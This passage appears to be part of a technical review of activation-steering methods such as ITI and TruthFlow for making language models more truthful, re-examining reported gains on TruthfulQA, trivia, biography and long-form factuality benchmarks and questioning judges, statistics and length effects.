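ITI could have lowered True by making the model give more false answers or by making it fail to answer. If GPT-4 never labelled an uninformative answer as true, dividing True by Info gives the accuracy of the informative answers alone. With ITI, this accuracy rises from 39.9% to 41.1% on HaluEval, but falls from 66.3% to 63.6% on Natural Questions and from 73.9% to 73.2% on TriviaQA. Under this assumption, ITI mostly made the model answer fewer questions, and the answers it did give were about as accurate as before.

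The assumption is plausible for HaluEval but less certain for the other two. Wang and colleagues do not publish the steered answers or the share that were both true and informative. An answer can also be uninformative without being a refusal. The examples of uninformative answers they gave GPT-4 include "I have no comment", but also just "No" and an answer that only repeats a name from the question.

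If the assumption holds, True\*Info overstates the damage because it counts the same failed answers against the model twice. The share of HaluEval answers that were both true and informative would have fallen by 11 points, while True\*Info fell by almost 18. A wrong name can also mislead someone in a way that a refusal doesn't. A grader like the one for OpenAI's SimpleQA test, which labels unattempted questions separately, would show which kind of failure ITI caused.

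### How TruthFlow steers

Wang and colleagues doubted that a single direction like ITI's could work for every question. They compared Llama-2-7B-Chat's activations for a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question and found that the difference often pointed away from the average direction. TruthFlow therefore trains a small network to predict a separate correction for each question.

The training data consist of two vectors per question, both from the same middle layer of the language model. The first, *h*, is the activation at the last token of the question. The second, *d*, is the average activation over the tokens of the correct answer minus the average over the tokens of an incorrect answer, with each answer appended separately to the question. This resembles ITI's mean difference, but for a single question.

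The network learns to get from *h* to *d* by a technique called flow matching. Picture a straight line between the two vectors:

$$z_t = (1-t)\,h + t\,d, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

The network receives a point on this line and the value of *t*, and learns to output the direction of travel, *d* − *h*. For a new question, *d* is unknown, so the method starts at *h*, follows the network's directions in 16 small steps, and takes the end point as its predicted correction.

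The prediction also contains details of the question that have nothing to do with truth. To remove them, Wang and colleagues keep only the part of the prediction that lies along the top *k* singular vectors of the training corrections, which are the directions that account for most of the variation among them. They multiply this part by a strength α and add it to the layer's activations at every token of the question and the answer. Each question therefore gets its own correction, which stays the same throughout the answer.

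For Llama-3, discarding the rest of the prediction seems to matter more than making a separate prediction for each question. TruthFlow raised True on TruthfulQA from 52.3% to 53.6% without this step and to 64.8% with it. The comparison is not exact, because Wang and colleagues used a strength of 1.0 without the step and 4.3 with it.

### TruthFlow's gains outside TruthfulQA

TruthFlow gained 12.5 points on TruthfulQA, which is 51 of the 409 test questions. Its True score rose by 0.08 points on HaluEval, 0.23 on Natural Questions and 0.88 on TriviaQA. These three gains average 0.4 points, about a thirtieth of the gain on TruthfulQA.

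TruthFlow gained 8 correct answers out of 10,000 on HaluEval, 8 out of 3,610 on Natural Questions and 32 out of 3,610 on TriviaQA. Each gain is smaller than one unpaired standard error. A paired test could be more favourable, but the gain on Natural Questions would reach two standard errors only if steering changed whether the answer was correct on 16 questions or fewer. For TriviaQA that limit is about 256 questions, so a small real improvement is possible there.

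Wang and colleagues write that TruthFlow "significantly enhances" both True and True\*Info, and they call its generalisation exceptional. Their numbers show only that TruthFlow did no measurable harm on the three datasets, whereas ITI did a lot of harm.

Even that result depends on how strongly TruthFlow steered. Wang and colleagues used these settings for Llama-3:

| Test | Strength α | Layer | Directions kept (*k*) | Training epochs |
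|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 4.3 | 12 | 10 | 25 |
| HaluEval | 0.5 | 13 | 20 | 30 |
| Natural Questions | 1.5 | 13 | 20 | 30 |
| TriviaQA | 0.5 | 13 | 20 | 35 |

The steering strength α on HaluEval and TriviaQA was about a ninth of that on TruthfulQA. This ratio is only a rough guide to the relative size of the corrections, since keeping more directions can make a correction longer. Any steering method leaves the answers almost unchanged if α is small enough, even if its vectors have nothing to do with truth. Scores close to the unsteered model's are therefore weak evidence that the corrections suit the new questions.

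Wang and colleagues explain that they adjusted the settings because they now trained on all of TruthfulQA instead of half. But all three transfer tests used the same training set, so this can't explain why α and the number of epochs differ between them. They don't state which questions they used to choose the values. If they used the test questions themselves, the small gains could come from picking the values that scored best on them. The experiment is closer to retuning the method for each test, with the training data unchanged, than to reusing a fixed vector. A run at the original strength of 4.3 would show whether TruthFlow avoids ITI's losses because its corrections are better or because they are weaker.

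### Why ranking and writing can come apart

ITI lowered the scores for written answers on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, although it had raised the multiple-choice scores of two older models on the same datasets. None of these experiments used both formats, so the reversal could come from the format alone, or from the model or the ITI settings.

This example uses two trivia questions with invented probabilities. For simplicity, each answer is a single token, and the model writes the most probable token. The probabilities don't add up to 1 because many other tokens share the rest.

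| Possible answer | Question A, unsteered | Question A, steered | Question B, unsteered | Question B, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct name | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4's false name | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| A third name | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| A refusal | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

A multiple-choice test compares only the first two rows. Without steering, the model gets question A right and question B wrong. Steering makes the correct name less probable on both questions, but the false name loses more probability, so the model gets both right and accuracy rises from 50% to 100%. When the model writes its own answers, steering lowers accuracy from 50% to zero. On question A, the model refuses instead of giving the correct name, and on question B, it writes the third name with or without steering.

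Errors can also build up in longer written answers, because any strange word the steered model produces stays in the text it continues from. In a multiple-choice test, the text of each candidate answer is fixed, so a steered model that assigns a high probability to a strange word is still given the next word of the prepared answer.

This explanation is a hypothesis, though two other papers have related findings. *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) reports that certain activations are consistently higher, or consistently lower, for the true answer than for an untrue answer to the same question. But their overall level varies so much between questions that true and untrue answers overlap when all the questions are pooled. The signal is clear only when comparing two answers to the same question, as in a multiple-choice test, and a model that writes a single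 answer has no second one to compare. This finding is only indirect support for a claim about steering attention heads, because it concerns the detection of true answers in a model's feed-forward modules.

In one experiment in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025) used a mean-difference vector to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct sound sad. At a strength of 0.4, the model's answer to a question about how to define art was readable and relevant. At 0.6, it kept repeating the phrase "a sense of" and no longer answered the question. They suspect that strong steering produces activations unlike the model's normal ones, but they did not test this. Such a breakdown would lower both the True and Info scores of written answers, but a test that only ranks prepared answers might not detect it.

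A direct test of the hypothesis would apply one vector at one strength to Llama-3 and score the same 3,610 questions both as multiple choice and as written answers. If the multiple-choice score rose while the written answers got worse, the format would be responsible for the difference.

### Was the comparison fair to ITI?

The ITI scores come from Wang and colleagues, who were presenting a competing method, TruthFlow. They list TruthFlow's settings for each dataset but not ITI's strength or the number of heads it steered. ITI scored 11 points below the unsteered model on HaluEval, which would be unlikely if they had retuned its strength for each dataset and included weak settings among the candidates. They may therefore have compared a weakened TruthFlow with ITI at full strength.

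The steering strength can determine whether ITI raises or lowers accuracy, even on the benchmark that supplied the vector. *REAL* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested different strengths for Llama-2-7B-Chat on TruthfulQA. MC1 was 28.5% without steering, 35.2% with ITI at a strength of 10, and 26.1% at a strength of 20.

ITI also produced little improvement on TruthfulQA that could transfer to other tests. It raised Llama-3's True score from 52.3% to only 54.5%, a gain of nine questions out of 409, which is well within sampling error. Part of the reason may be that Llama-3 uses grouped-query attention, in which several attention heads share part of their computation. Zhan and colleagues suspect that this makes ITI less effective.

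Still, Info on TruthfulQA fell only slightly under ITI, from 91.7% without steering to 90.5%. If the transfer tests used the same strength, the steered model could still give informative answers to questions about misconceptions but not to many questions from HaluEval. That would be a failure of transfer, not just a sign that the strength was too high for the model in general.

The scores also depend on one judge, GPT-4. For HaluEval, it labelled three answers at a time to save money, always with the unsteered model's answer first, TruthFlow's second and ITI's third. If GPT-4 is harsher on the last answer in a list, only ITI's scores are lowered. Answer order can't explain the losses in True on the other two datasets, where GPT-4 labelled each answer separately.

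Info is particularly sensitive to the judge's instructions. *TruthFlow* reports that 90% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's unsteered answers on TruthfulQA are informative under its instructions. Zhan and colleagues report 5% for the same model and benchmark, using a different judge, gpt-5-mini, and requiring substantial, concrete detail. Comparisons within one paper are less affected, because the judge applies the same standard to every method. But a model whose answers become shorter under steering could lose a lot of Info under one set of instructions and very little under another.

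### Written answers with vectors from the same dataset

If the losses arose because TruthfulQA's misconceptions have little to do with trivia, a vector fitted on trivia should do better. *Enhanced Language Model Truthfulness with Learnable Intervention and Uncertainty Expression* (Fatahi Bayat, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tests this. It fits ITI separately for each dataset, using 1,000 questions each from Natural Questions and TriviaQA with false answers from GPT-4, and tests it on written answers to other questions from the same dataset. The Natural Questions and TriviaQA results therefore show the effect of refitting, rather than transfer from TruthfulQA, although all three datasets appear in the same table.

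The reported TA score is the geometric mean of accuracy and truthfulness. An answer counts as truthful if it is accurate or if the model replies "I have no comment". ITI's scores below are for the best of five steering strengths, chosen after the test results were known.

| Model | Natural Questions, unsteered | Natural Questions, ITI | TriviaQA, unsteered | TriviaQA, ITI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 29.2 | 31.7 | 70.0 | 70.7 |
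| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 32.7 | 33.9 | 76.1 | 76.2 |
| Vicuna-7B | 30.0 | 30.3 | 67.7 | 68.3 |

Even with vectors from the same dataset and a favourable choice of strength, ITI gained at most 2.5 points on Natural Questions and 0.7 on TriviaQA. The much older and smaller GPT-2 models gained more, with GPT-2 large, for example, going from 32.3 to 50.4 on TriviaQA. But TA can rise through refusals alone. A model with an accuracy of 32% would reach a TA of about 50 if it kept its correct answers and refused just under half of the questions.

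Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also observed that different questions need different steering strengths. With Llama-2-7B-Chat, some answers to Natural Questions became correct under weak steering and others only under strong steering. Their method, LITO, therefore generates five answers at strengths from 5 to 25. A small network estimates which are accurate, and LITO returns whichever of these the model is most confident in, or "I have no comment" if there are none. This raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's TA on Natural Questions to 38.8. A single strength can therefore miss correct answers that the same vector would produce at another strength, though some of LITO's gain may come from well-placed refusals.

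Guardieiro and colleagues used the same model as the TruthFlow test, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for their experiment on TriviaQA. They fitted five kinds of steering vector on questions the model had answered correctly or incorrectly, and counted a written answer as correct if it matched the expected one. The unsteered model got 52% right. Accuracy was 47% with the mean-difference vector, 50% with a probe direction modelled on ITI's, and between 38% and 51% with the other three. The margins of error are about 10 points either way, so most of these drops could be due to chance, and a loss as large as ITI's 5.5 points could go unnoticed. But the results show no sign that fitting on trivia helped.

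Vectors fitted on trivia also did little to improve chat models' written trivia answers. This makes it less likely that the mismatch between TruthfulQA's misconceptions and trivia questions is the only problem.

### A gain on questions that need several steps

Zhan and colleagues found that ITI improved results outside TruthfulQA. Their own method, REAL, replaces ITI's linear probes with a more complex procedure for choosing attention heads. To test whether the choice of heads carries over to other datasets, they selected heads on TruthfulQA and used them to steer Llama-2-7B-Chat on CLUTRR and MQuAKE. In CLUTRR, the model reads a short story about a family and has to work out how two people are related. Answering a MQuAKE question requires linking several facts in a row.

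They scored answers by exact match with the reference answer.

| Dataset | Questions | Unsteered (%) | ITI (%) | ITI with REAL's heads (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLUTRR | 450 | 38.00 | 47.00 | 51.33 |
| MQuAKE | 864 | 20.95 | 30.40 | 36.40 |

ITI gained 9.0 points on CLUTRR and 9.5 on MQuAKE, or about 2.7 and 4.5 unpaired standard errors. Zhan and colleagues say they reused the heads without further tuning, but don't explicitly say they reused the vectors. They probably did, since their overview of the data lists no training questions for either dataset. If so, this is vector transfer, and it goes in the opposite direction from the TruthFlow test.

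MQuAKE is the more relevant of the two for factual accuracy. CLUTRR's stories supply all the necessary facts, so the model doesn't need to recall anything, and a gain there reflects better reasoning or a better answer format. Exact match is sensitive to wording. If the correct answer is "aunt", a chat model that writes a whole sentence may get no credit, while a steered model that writes only "aunt" does. Zhan and colleagues don't report whether steering changed the length or form of the answers on these datasets. Regrading the same answers with a judge that accepts any correct wording would show how much of the gain comes from more correct answers.

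## Biographies and medical answers

The written answers discussed so far were short enough for a judge to label each one as a whole. Biographies mix correct and incorrect claims, so researchers often score them with FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023.

### How FActScore works

Suppose a model writes this about an invented musician: "Marta Lindqvist is a Swedish cellist, born in Uppsala in 1962. She studied in Vienna, won the Hallberg Prize in 1985 and has recorded twelve albums." One language model splits the biography into separate claims, and another checks each claim against a reference, usually the person's Wikipedia page.

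| Claim | Reference page | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| She is Swedish | agrees | yes |
| She is a cellist | agrees | yes |
| She was born in Uppsala | agrees | yes |
| She was born in 1962 | gives 1964 | no |
| She studied in Vienna | agrees | yes |
| She won the Hallberg Prize | agrees | yes |
| She won it in 1985 | gives 1987 | no |
| She has recorded twelve albums | gives no number | no |

The page supports five of the eight claims, so the FActScore is 62.5%. The claim about the albums may be true, but it counts as unsupported because it isn't on the page.

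Steering could raise this share to 75% in at least three ways:

| Version of the biography | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 5 | 3 | 62.5% |
| Steered, with claims left out | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| Steered, with one claim corrected | 6 | 2 | 75% |
| Steered, with claims added | 9 | 3 | 75% |

The first steered version has fewer errors but also two fewer correct facts. The second corrects an error. The third has as many errors as the original and four more correct facts.

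### ITI refitted on biographies and medical answers

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) used FActScore to test ITI on longer answers from LLaMA-7B and Llama-2-7B. They were mainly studying their own training method, and ITI was one of the methods they compared it with.

The first task was to write a short biography of a well-known person, with 296 people for training and 59 for testing. The second was to answer questions about common medical conditions, such as "What are the symptoms of a stroke?", with 150 conditions for training and 50 for testing. LLaMA-7B wrote several sample texts for each prompt. GPT-3.5 then extracted the claims, and a version of LLaMA-7B trained for fact-checking compared them with Wikipedia.

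Tian and colleagues first fine-tuned both models on all the sample texts, good and bad, so that they would answer in the right form. These fine-tuned models are the unsteered baseline. For ITI, they trained the probes on individual claims from the training texts, using FActScore to label each claim, and steered the models from the incorrect claims towards the correct ones. They did not use TruthfulQA for this, so the experiment tests ITI refitted on other data.

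The table shows the average number of correct and incorrect claims per text and the share that was correct.

| Task and model | Correct, unsteered | Incorrect, unsteered | Share, unsteered | Correct, ITI | Incorrect, ITI | Share, ITI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, LLaMA-7B | 13.78 | 12.16 | 56.8% | 11.67 | 6.69 | 66.9% |
| Biographies, Llama-2-7B | 12.19 | 5.19 | 70.1% | 18.50 | 5.75 | 76.0% |
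| Medical, LLaMA-7B | 10.75 | 6.31 | 63.0% | 8.91 | 5.16 | 63.3% |
| Medical, Llama-2-7B | 11.75 | 6.75 | 63.5% | 10.97 | 4.06 | 73.0% |

(The shares for LLaMA-7B's biographies are a little higher than the counts imply, which would be 53.1% and 63.6%, but the gain is almost the same.)

With ITI, the share of correct claims rose clearly in three of the four comparisons, but for different reasons. LLaMA-7B's biographies lost 45% of their incorrect claims and 15% of their correct ones. Llama-2's biographies contained 52% more correct claims and 11% more incorrect ones. In the medical answers, Llama-2 lost 40% of its incorrect claims and only 7% of its correct ones, which is probably the most useful change of the four. LLaMA-7B's medical answers lost 18% of their incorrect claims and 17% of their correct ones, so they contained fewer claims but the share of correct ones barely changed. None of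 the four comparisons showed both more correct claims and fewer incorrect ones.

Meta's chat training and ITI had similar effects on the numbers of correct and incorrect claims in Llama-2's biographies. Tian and colleagues tested the chat version without steering, and its biographies averaged 19.03 correct and 6.41 incorrect claims, so 74.8% of its claims were correct.

### Could shorter texts explain the gains?

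Models tend to be less accurate in longer answers. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people at five lengths. About 94.5% of the claims were correct at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at around 500. For descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as a virus, the share of correct claims fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

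Zhao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the model running out of facts it has learned well. They found little evidence that early errors cause later ones. When they changed a correct first sentence to an incorrect one and had GPT-4o continue from there, 91.2% of the later claims were correct, compared with 90.8% after the original sentence. This makes it less likely that a single early error in a long steered text would lead to more errors later, but the steering itself could still do harm because it continues at every token.

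LLaMA-7B's steered biographies averaged 18.4 claims, down from 25.9 without steering. They had 2.1 fewer correct claims and 5.5 fewer incorrect ones. If ITI only ended each biography earlier, 72% of the claims it cut off would have to be wrong, compared with 47% in the full unsteered biography. GPT-4o's accuracy doesn't fall nearly that steeply over the course of a biography, but LLaMA-7B has far less factual knowledge and might run out of reliable facts much sooner. Tian and colleagues could easily have checked this by cutting the unsteered biographies off after 18 claims and scoring what was left.

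Llama-2's biographies became 40% longer with ITI, so shorter text can't explain their gain. If longer texts are harder to get right, the extra length would have made the gain smaller.

### Sampling error with many claims per text

Tian and colleagues give no standard errors, and they may have scored fewer texts than the size of their test sets suggests. In their main table, 42 of the 44 average claim counts match a multiple of 1/32 after rounding (13.78 is 441/32, for example), whereas only about 14 would match by chance. Each average therefore probably comes from 32 texts.

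If all claims were independent, the gain would be 3.9 standard errors for LLaMA-7B's biographies, 2.4 for Llama-2's biographies and 3.4 for Llama-2's medical answers. But claims in the same text are not independent. A model that confuses two people with the same name will get many claims wrong at once. If a text has *m* claims and the correlation between them is ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of

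$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\,\rho}$$

With 20 claims per text and a modest correlation of 0.1, this factor is 1.7, which reduces the three gains to 2.3, 1.4 and 2.0 standard errors. ITI probably raised the share of correct claims overall, but the evidence for any one row of the table is weaker than it would be if its hundreds of claims were independent.

### Training on the same labels

Tian and colleagues proposed using FActScore's verdicts to train the model. For each prompt, they compared every pair of sample texts and treated the one with the higher share of correct claims as better. They then applied direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the model's weights to make the better text more probable relative to the worse one.

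| Share of correct claims | Unsteered | ITI | Trained on FActScore preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, LLaMA-7B | 56.8% | 66.9% | 81.2% |
| Biographies, Llama-2-7B | 70.1% | 76.0% | 89.5% |
| Medical, LLaMA-7B | 63.0% | 63.3% | 70.7% |
| Medical, Llama-2-7B | 63.5% | 73.0% | 78.3% |

Training produced more correct claims and fewer incorrect ones than the baseline in all four cases. On Llama-2's biographies, ITI produced slightly more correct claims than training (18.5 against 17.1) but nearly three times as many incorrect ones (5.75 against 2.00).

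Both methods used FActScore's verdicts on the same kind of training texts, so the verdicts contained enough information for a much larger improvement than ITI achieved. ITI's gain on biographies was 41% of training's gain with LLaMA-7B and 30% with Llama-2. One likely reason is that ITI pushes the model in the same direction at every token, while training can change what the model does for different people and at different points in a text. ITI's setup could also matter, but Tian and colleagues don't report the steering strength or how they chose it.

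### How far to trust FActScore

Tian and colleagues used FActScore both to produce the training labels and to measure the results, so a method could score higher by fitting the metric's mistakes, without becoming more accurate. To check for this, they hired people through Prolific, a recruitment website, to count the total and incorrect facts in LLaMA-7B's texts using the relevant Wikipedia article.

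| Texts by LLaMA-7B | Before training, people | After training, people | Before training, FActScore | After training, FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 58.2% | 84.6% | 66.9% | 92.1% |
| Medical answers | 66.2% | 83.8% | 53.4% | 80.6% |

The trained model was more accurate according to both human evaluation and FActScore. FActScore gave higher scores than people did for the biographies and lower scores for the medical answers. The two measures showed a similar improvement for biographies (26.4 points in human evaluation and 25.2 with FActScore), but FActScore overstated the improvement for medical answers, at 27.2 points instead of 17.6.

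The check covers the baseline and the trained model but not ITI, so it supports ITI's scores only indirectly. It also suggests how much FActScore varies between samples. The untrained LLaMA-7B scored 66.9% on biographies here and 56.8% in the main results, presumably because the texts were different, and this ten-point gap is as large as ITI's gain.

Zhao and colleagues tested FActScore more directly, on 786 separate claims from biographies. Its verdicts matched the majority of three human annotators on only 70% of the claims, compared with 89% for the team's own method, which searches Google when Wikipedia doesn't support a claim. Because the annotators could use the whole internet, the test showed that FActScore rejects true claims that appear only on pages other than the subject's, an error that annotators restricted to one article would miss. In a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty,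 for example, it rejected the claim that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*, because this is on the film's page and not on Flaherty's.

Such mistakes matter little if they affect steered and unsteered texts equally. But if steering makes a model drop side details and keep to the facts found at the start of a typical Wikipedia article, FActScore will rise even if the dropped details were true.

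### A TruthfulQA vector on page-long answers

Vectors fitted on TruthfulQA are rarely tested on long-form answers, even in papers that cover both TruthfulQA and long-form tasks. *Integrative Decoding* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2024) evaluated six models on TruthfulQA, short biographies and the long-form benchmark LongFact, but didn't include ITI. The method closest to ITI in its comparison is DoLa, which contrasts the predictions of a model's later and earlier layers and uses no truth vector. DoLa changed the share of correct facts on LongFact by at most half a point. *Building Task Bots with Self-learning for Enhanced Adaptability, Extensibility, and Factuality* (2025) reports results on TruthfulQA and on BioGEN, a biography test introduced in *Self-Alignment for Factuality* (2024), but gives ITI scores only for TruthfulQA.

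In *Distributional Surgery for Language Model Activations*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) fitted ITI on TruthfulQA and applied it to LongFact, because LongFact has no labelled true and false answers from which to fit new vectors. They did the same with their own method, RADIANT, which uses probes to detect activations associated with false answers and edits only those. They tested both methods on Alibaba's Qwen2-7B-Instruct and on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2.

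LongFact is a set of prompts for detailed descriptions of an object, and the answers often exceed a thousand tokens. A language model splits each answer into facts, and GPT-4 labels each one true or false. Precision is the share of facts that are true. Recall@128 is the number of true facts divided by 128, so it falls if a model keeps its precision high by writing less. F1@128 is the harmonic mean of the two.

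*Integrative Decoding* shows why recall matters. In one method it tested, Llama-3-8B-Instruct writes several answers and then a new one from the parts they share. This raised precision from 90.0% to 92.5% but lowered recall from 70.7% to 47.3%, a loss of about 30 of the answers' 90 true facts.

Nguyen and colleagues used 120 prompts and found much smaller changes.

| Model | Steering | Precision (%) | Recall@128 (%) | F1@128 (%) |
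|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | None | 87.54 | 55.42 | 69.02 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | ITI | 88.01 | 56.73 | 68.50 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | RADIANT | 88.52 | 56.17 | 70.13 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | None | 88.18 | 59.23 | 72.15 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | ITI | 87.82 | 58.73 | 72.20 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | RADIANT | 89.03 | 59.22 | 73.73 |

They conclude that ITI transfers well to Qwen2 and performs poorly on Mistral. But ITI raised precision by 0.5 points on Qwen2 and lowered it by 0.4 points on Mistral. The average number of true facts per answer rose from about 71 to 73 on Qwen2 and fell from 76 to 75 on Mistral. Even if all the facts were independent, the standard error of the difference in precision would be nearly half a point, so neither change in precision can be distinguished from chance. RADIANT's gains of 1.0 and 0.9 points are about two standard errors under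 the same generous assumption.

The F1 scores look unreliable. With Qwen2, ITI raised precision and recall but lowered F1, and with Mistral it lowered precision and recall but raised F1. An average of F1 scores can't be higher than the F1 of the average precision and recall. For the unsteered Qwen2, that limit is 67.9%, but the table lists 69.02%. Five of the six F1 scores exceed their limit, so at least one of the precision, recall and F1 columns must contain errors or come from different answers.

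The unsteered scores differ between papers by several times ITI's effect. Using the same models and evaluation code as Nguyen and colleagues, *Integrative Decoding* reports an unsteered precision of 90.0% for Qwen2 and 91.2% for Mistral, which is 2.5 and 3.0 points higher than their figures.

On the LongFact test, models steered with ITI wrote about as many facts as before and were about as accurate, even though ITI acted on more than a thousand tokens in many of the answers. ITI did worse on the short trivia questions in *TruthFlow*, where it lowered accuracy and made many answers uninformative.

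The test is less informative about whether gains on TruthfulQA carry over, because steering did not always produce a gain there. With Mistral, ITI lowered both written-answer scores that Nguyen and colleagues report for TruthfulQA. There was also less room for improvement than in the biographies Tian and colleagues used, because the unsteered models already got almost nine out of ten facts right.

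### Length, detail and refusals

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) shows that a large gain in accuracy can come from shorter texts. Chat models wrote biographies, a filter removed claims that seemed wrong, and the models were trained on the rest. The most successful filter was a linear probe like those in ITI, applied to each claim.

For Mistral-7B-Instruct, this raised the share of correct claims from 29.6% to 76.6%. But the average biography shrank from 63 claims to fewer than 11, and refusals rose from 1% to 29%. When the training texts kept a random selection of claims instead, 53.4% of the model's claims were still correct, with 12.5 claims per biography and a similar refusal rate. About half of the improvement therefore didn't depend on choosing true claims over false ones.

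The study dealt with this by giving all the filters the same number of claims per training text. The probe still did better than a filter that checked the claims against Wikipedia (76.6% compared with 69.5%), with similar lengths and refusal rates. This supports a central assumption of ITI, that a model's activations contain usable information about whether a claim is true, and extends it to claims from long texts. However, the study trained new probes for each dataset and model, and used them to select training data, not to steer, so it provides no evidence that a probe or vector from TruthfulQA would work on biographies.

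Steering tests can't fix the number of claims in advance, but they can compare texts of equal length. Zhao and colleagues did this by telling GPT-4o how many words to write. If a weaker model doesn't follow such an instruction, researchers can shorten its unsteered texts afterwards. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a procedure in *Factuality on Demand* that could also be used here, though they use it to create training data. They ask the model how confident it is in each claim, then delete the claims it is least confident in first, until the remaining text is accurate enough.

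This would be a demanding baseline for ITI, because the truth vector would be unnecessary if cutting LLaMA-7B's unsteered biographies from 26 claims to 18 made them as accurate as the steered ones. Asking a model to be careful is a much weaker alternative. When Gong and colleagues told Mistral-7B-Instruct to give only information it was 80% confident in, 14.8% of its biographies had at least 80% of their claims supported, compared with 15.9% without the instruction.

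Gong and colleagues define informativeness as the total number of claims, correct or not, so a model counts as more informative when it adds invented prizes to a biography. Tian and colleagues avoid this problem by counting correct and incorrect claims separately.

Refusals should be counted separately, because a text without claims has no FActScore. Suppose a steered model refuses to write about 30 of 100 people and gets 80% of its claims right on the other 70. Its average is 80% if the refusals are left out and 56% if they count as zero. Which figure is more appropriate depends on how accurate the unsteered model was about those 30 people. If most of its claims were false, refusing is an improvement, but if most were correct, steering has removed useful answers.

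## Why two papers report opposite results for the same model

Researchers who test whether ITI's gains transfer assume that ITI improves scores on TruthfulQA itself. Two papers from 2025 report conflicting results on this for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Cheng and colleagues found that ITI raised every TruthfulQA score except Info, while Wang and colleagues, in *TruthFlow*, found that it lowered most of the scores. Both groups ran ITI as a baseline for their own method.

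| Score (%) | Cheng and colleagues, unsteered | Cheng and colleagues, ITI | *TruthFlow*, unsteered | *TruthFlow*, ITI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 66.83 | 94.49 | 49.39 | 48.17 |
| Info | 99.51 | 80.55 | 90.22 | 89.49 |
| True\*Info | 66.50 | 76.11 | 44.56 | 43.11 |
| MC1 | 33.41 | 38.31 | 32.03 | 30.81 |
| MC2 | 51.07 | 57.15 | 49.51 | 49.80 |

Wang and colleagues' results show no measurable effect from ITI, while Cheng and colleagues' show a gain, so "opposite" overstates the contrast. Wang and colleagues tested on 409 questions, and their percentages correspond to 202 truthful answers without steering and 197 with it. Correct answers on MC1 fell from 131 to 126. Each loss of five questions is about a third of an unpaired standard error, and MC2 rose slightly. Cheng and colleagues covered all 817 questions by fitting on one half of TruthfulQA, testing on the other, and then swapping.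 With ITI, the model gave about 226 more truthful answers and answered about 40 more MC1 questions correctly.

Chance can't explain the disagreement about True. The two changes differ by 28.9 points, which is more than seven standard errors even in the unpaired calculation. The changes in MC1 differ by 6.1 points, which is 1.5 standard errors unpaired, or 3.2 paired if steering changed the outcome on a tenth of the questions in both papers. Because MC1 needs no judge, this difference suggests that the two groups' steering really had different effects, but it is weak evidence on its own.

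### What a judge can explain

Suppose a share *t* of a model's answers is truthful. The judge wrongly rejects a share *r* of the truthful answers and wrongly accepts a share *a* of the false ones. The True score is then

$$T = t\,(1-r) + (1-t)\,a$$

If steering changes the real share by Δ*t*, the score changes by

$$\Delta T = (1 - r - a)\,\Delta t$$

The factor in brackets is positive for any judge that does better than guessing, so a judge with constant error rates can make a gain look smaller but can't make it look like a loss. The example below uses invented error rates for two judges grading the same answers.

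| Judge | Truthful answers rejected | False answers accepted | Score if 55% are truthful | Score if 96% are truthful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 3% | 30% | 66.9% | 94.3% |
| Strict | 12% | 2% | 49.3% | 84.6% |

The lenient judge's scores are close to those of Cheng and colleagues both before and after steering. The strict judge's score for the unsteered model is close to the one in *TruthFlow*. So two reasonable judges' scores for the same unsteered answers could differ by almost 18 points. But if the strict judge had also graded the steered answers, its scores would have risen by 35 points with steering.

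A judge could still hide a gain if it made more mistakes on steered answers than on unsteered ones. Non-answers are the most likely cause of such mistakes, because TruthfulQA's rules count them as truthful, while the instructions Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4 contain no such rule. Cheng and colleagues found that 19.45% of the steered answers were uninformative. If a judge had marked all of these false, the steered model's True score would still have been 75.0%, about 8 points above the unsteered model's. That is smaller than the 27.7-point gain Cheng and colleagues reported, but *TruthFlow* reports no gain.

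### Judges from GPT-3 to gpt-5-mini

The papers use different judges partly because OpenAI has shut down the original GPT-3 models, on which the first judges were based. Li and colleagues used the standard judges at the time, two fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters, one to label truthfulness and one to label informativeness. Cheng and colleagues used two open replacements, fine-tuned from Llama-2-7B and published by the Allen Institute for AI. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4, and Zhan and colleagues used gpt-5-mini, a newer and smaller OpenAI model.

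These judges also used different material. GPT-4 compared each answer with the question's reference answers, as on the trivia tests. Zhan and colleagues told gpt-5-mini to be a "strict, no-nonsense evaluator" and to reject any answer with a significant false claim, even if the answer was mostly correct. They also told it to count a refusal as truthful.

Li and colleagues checked their GPT-3 judges by grading answers from LLaMA-7B themselves, without knowing which answers were written with ITI. The judges overrated truthfulness slightly and underrated informativeness, errors that partly cancel out in True\*Info. Li and colleagues saw no sign that the judges were biased toward either version of the model, which they attribute to ITI not changing the style of the answers much. They don't report how often their grades agreed with the judges'.

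Their check is reassuring for LLaMA-7B and the GPT-3 judges, but it doesn't apply to the replacement judges. The explanation is also less convincing where steering is stronger. In Cheng and colleagues' results, ITI makes a fifth of a chat model's answers uninformative. It has probably changed the style of the answers too, which may change a judge's error rates.

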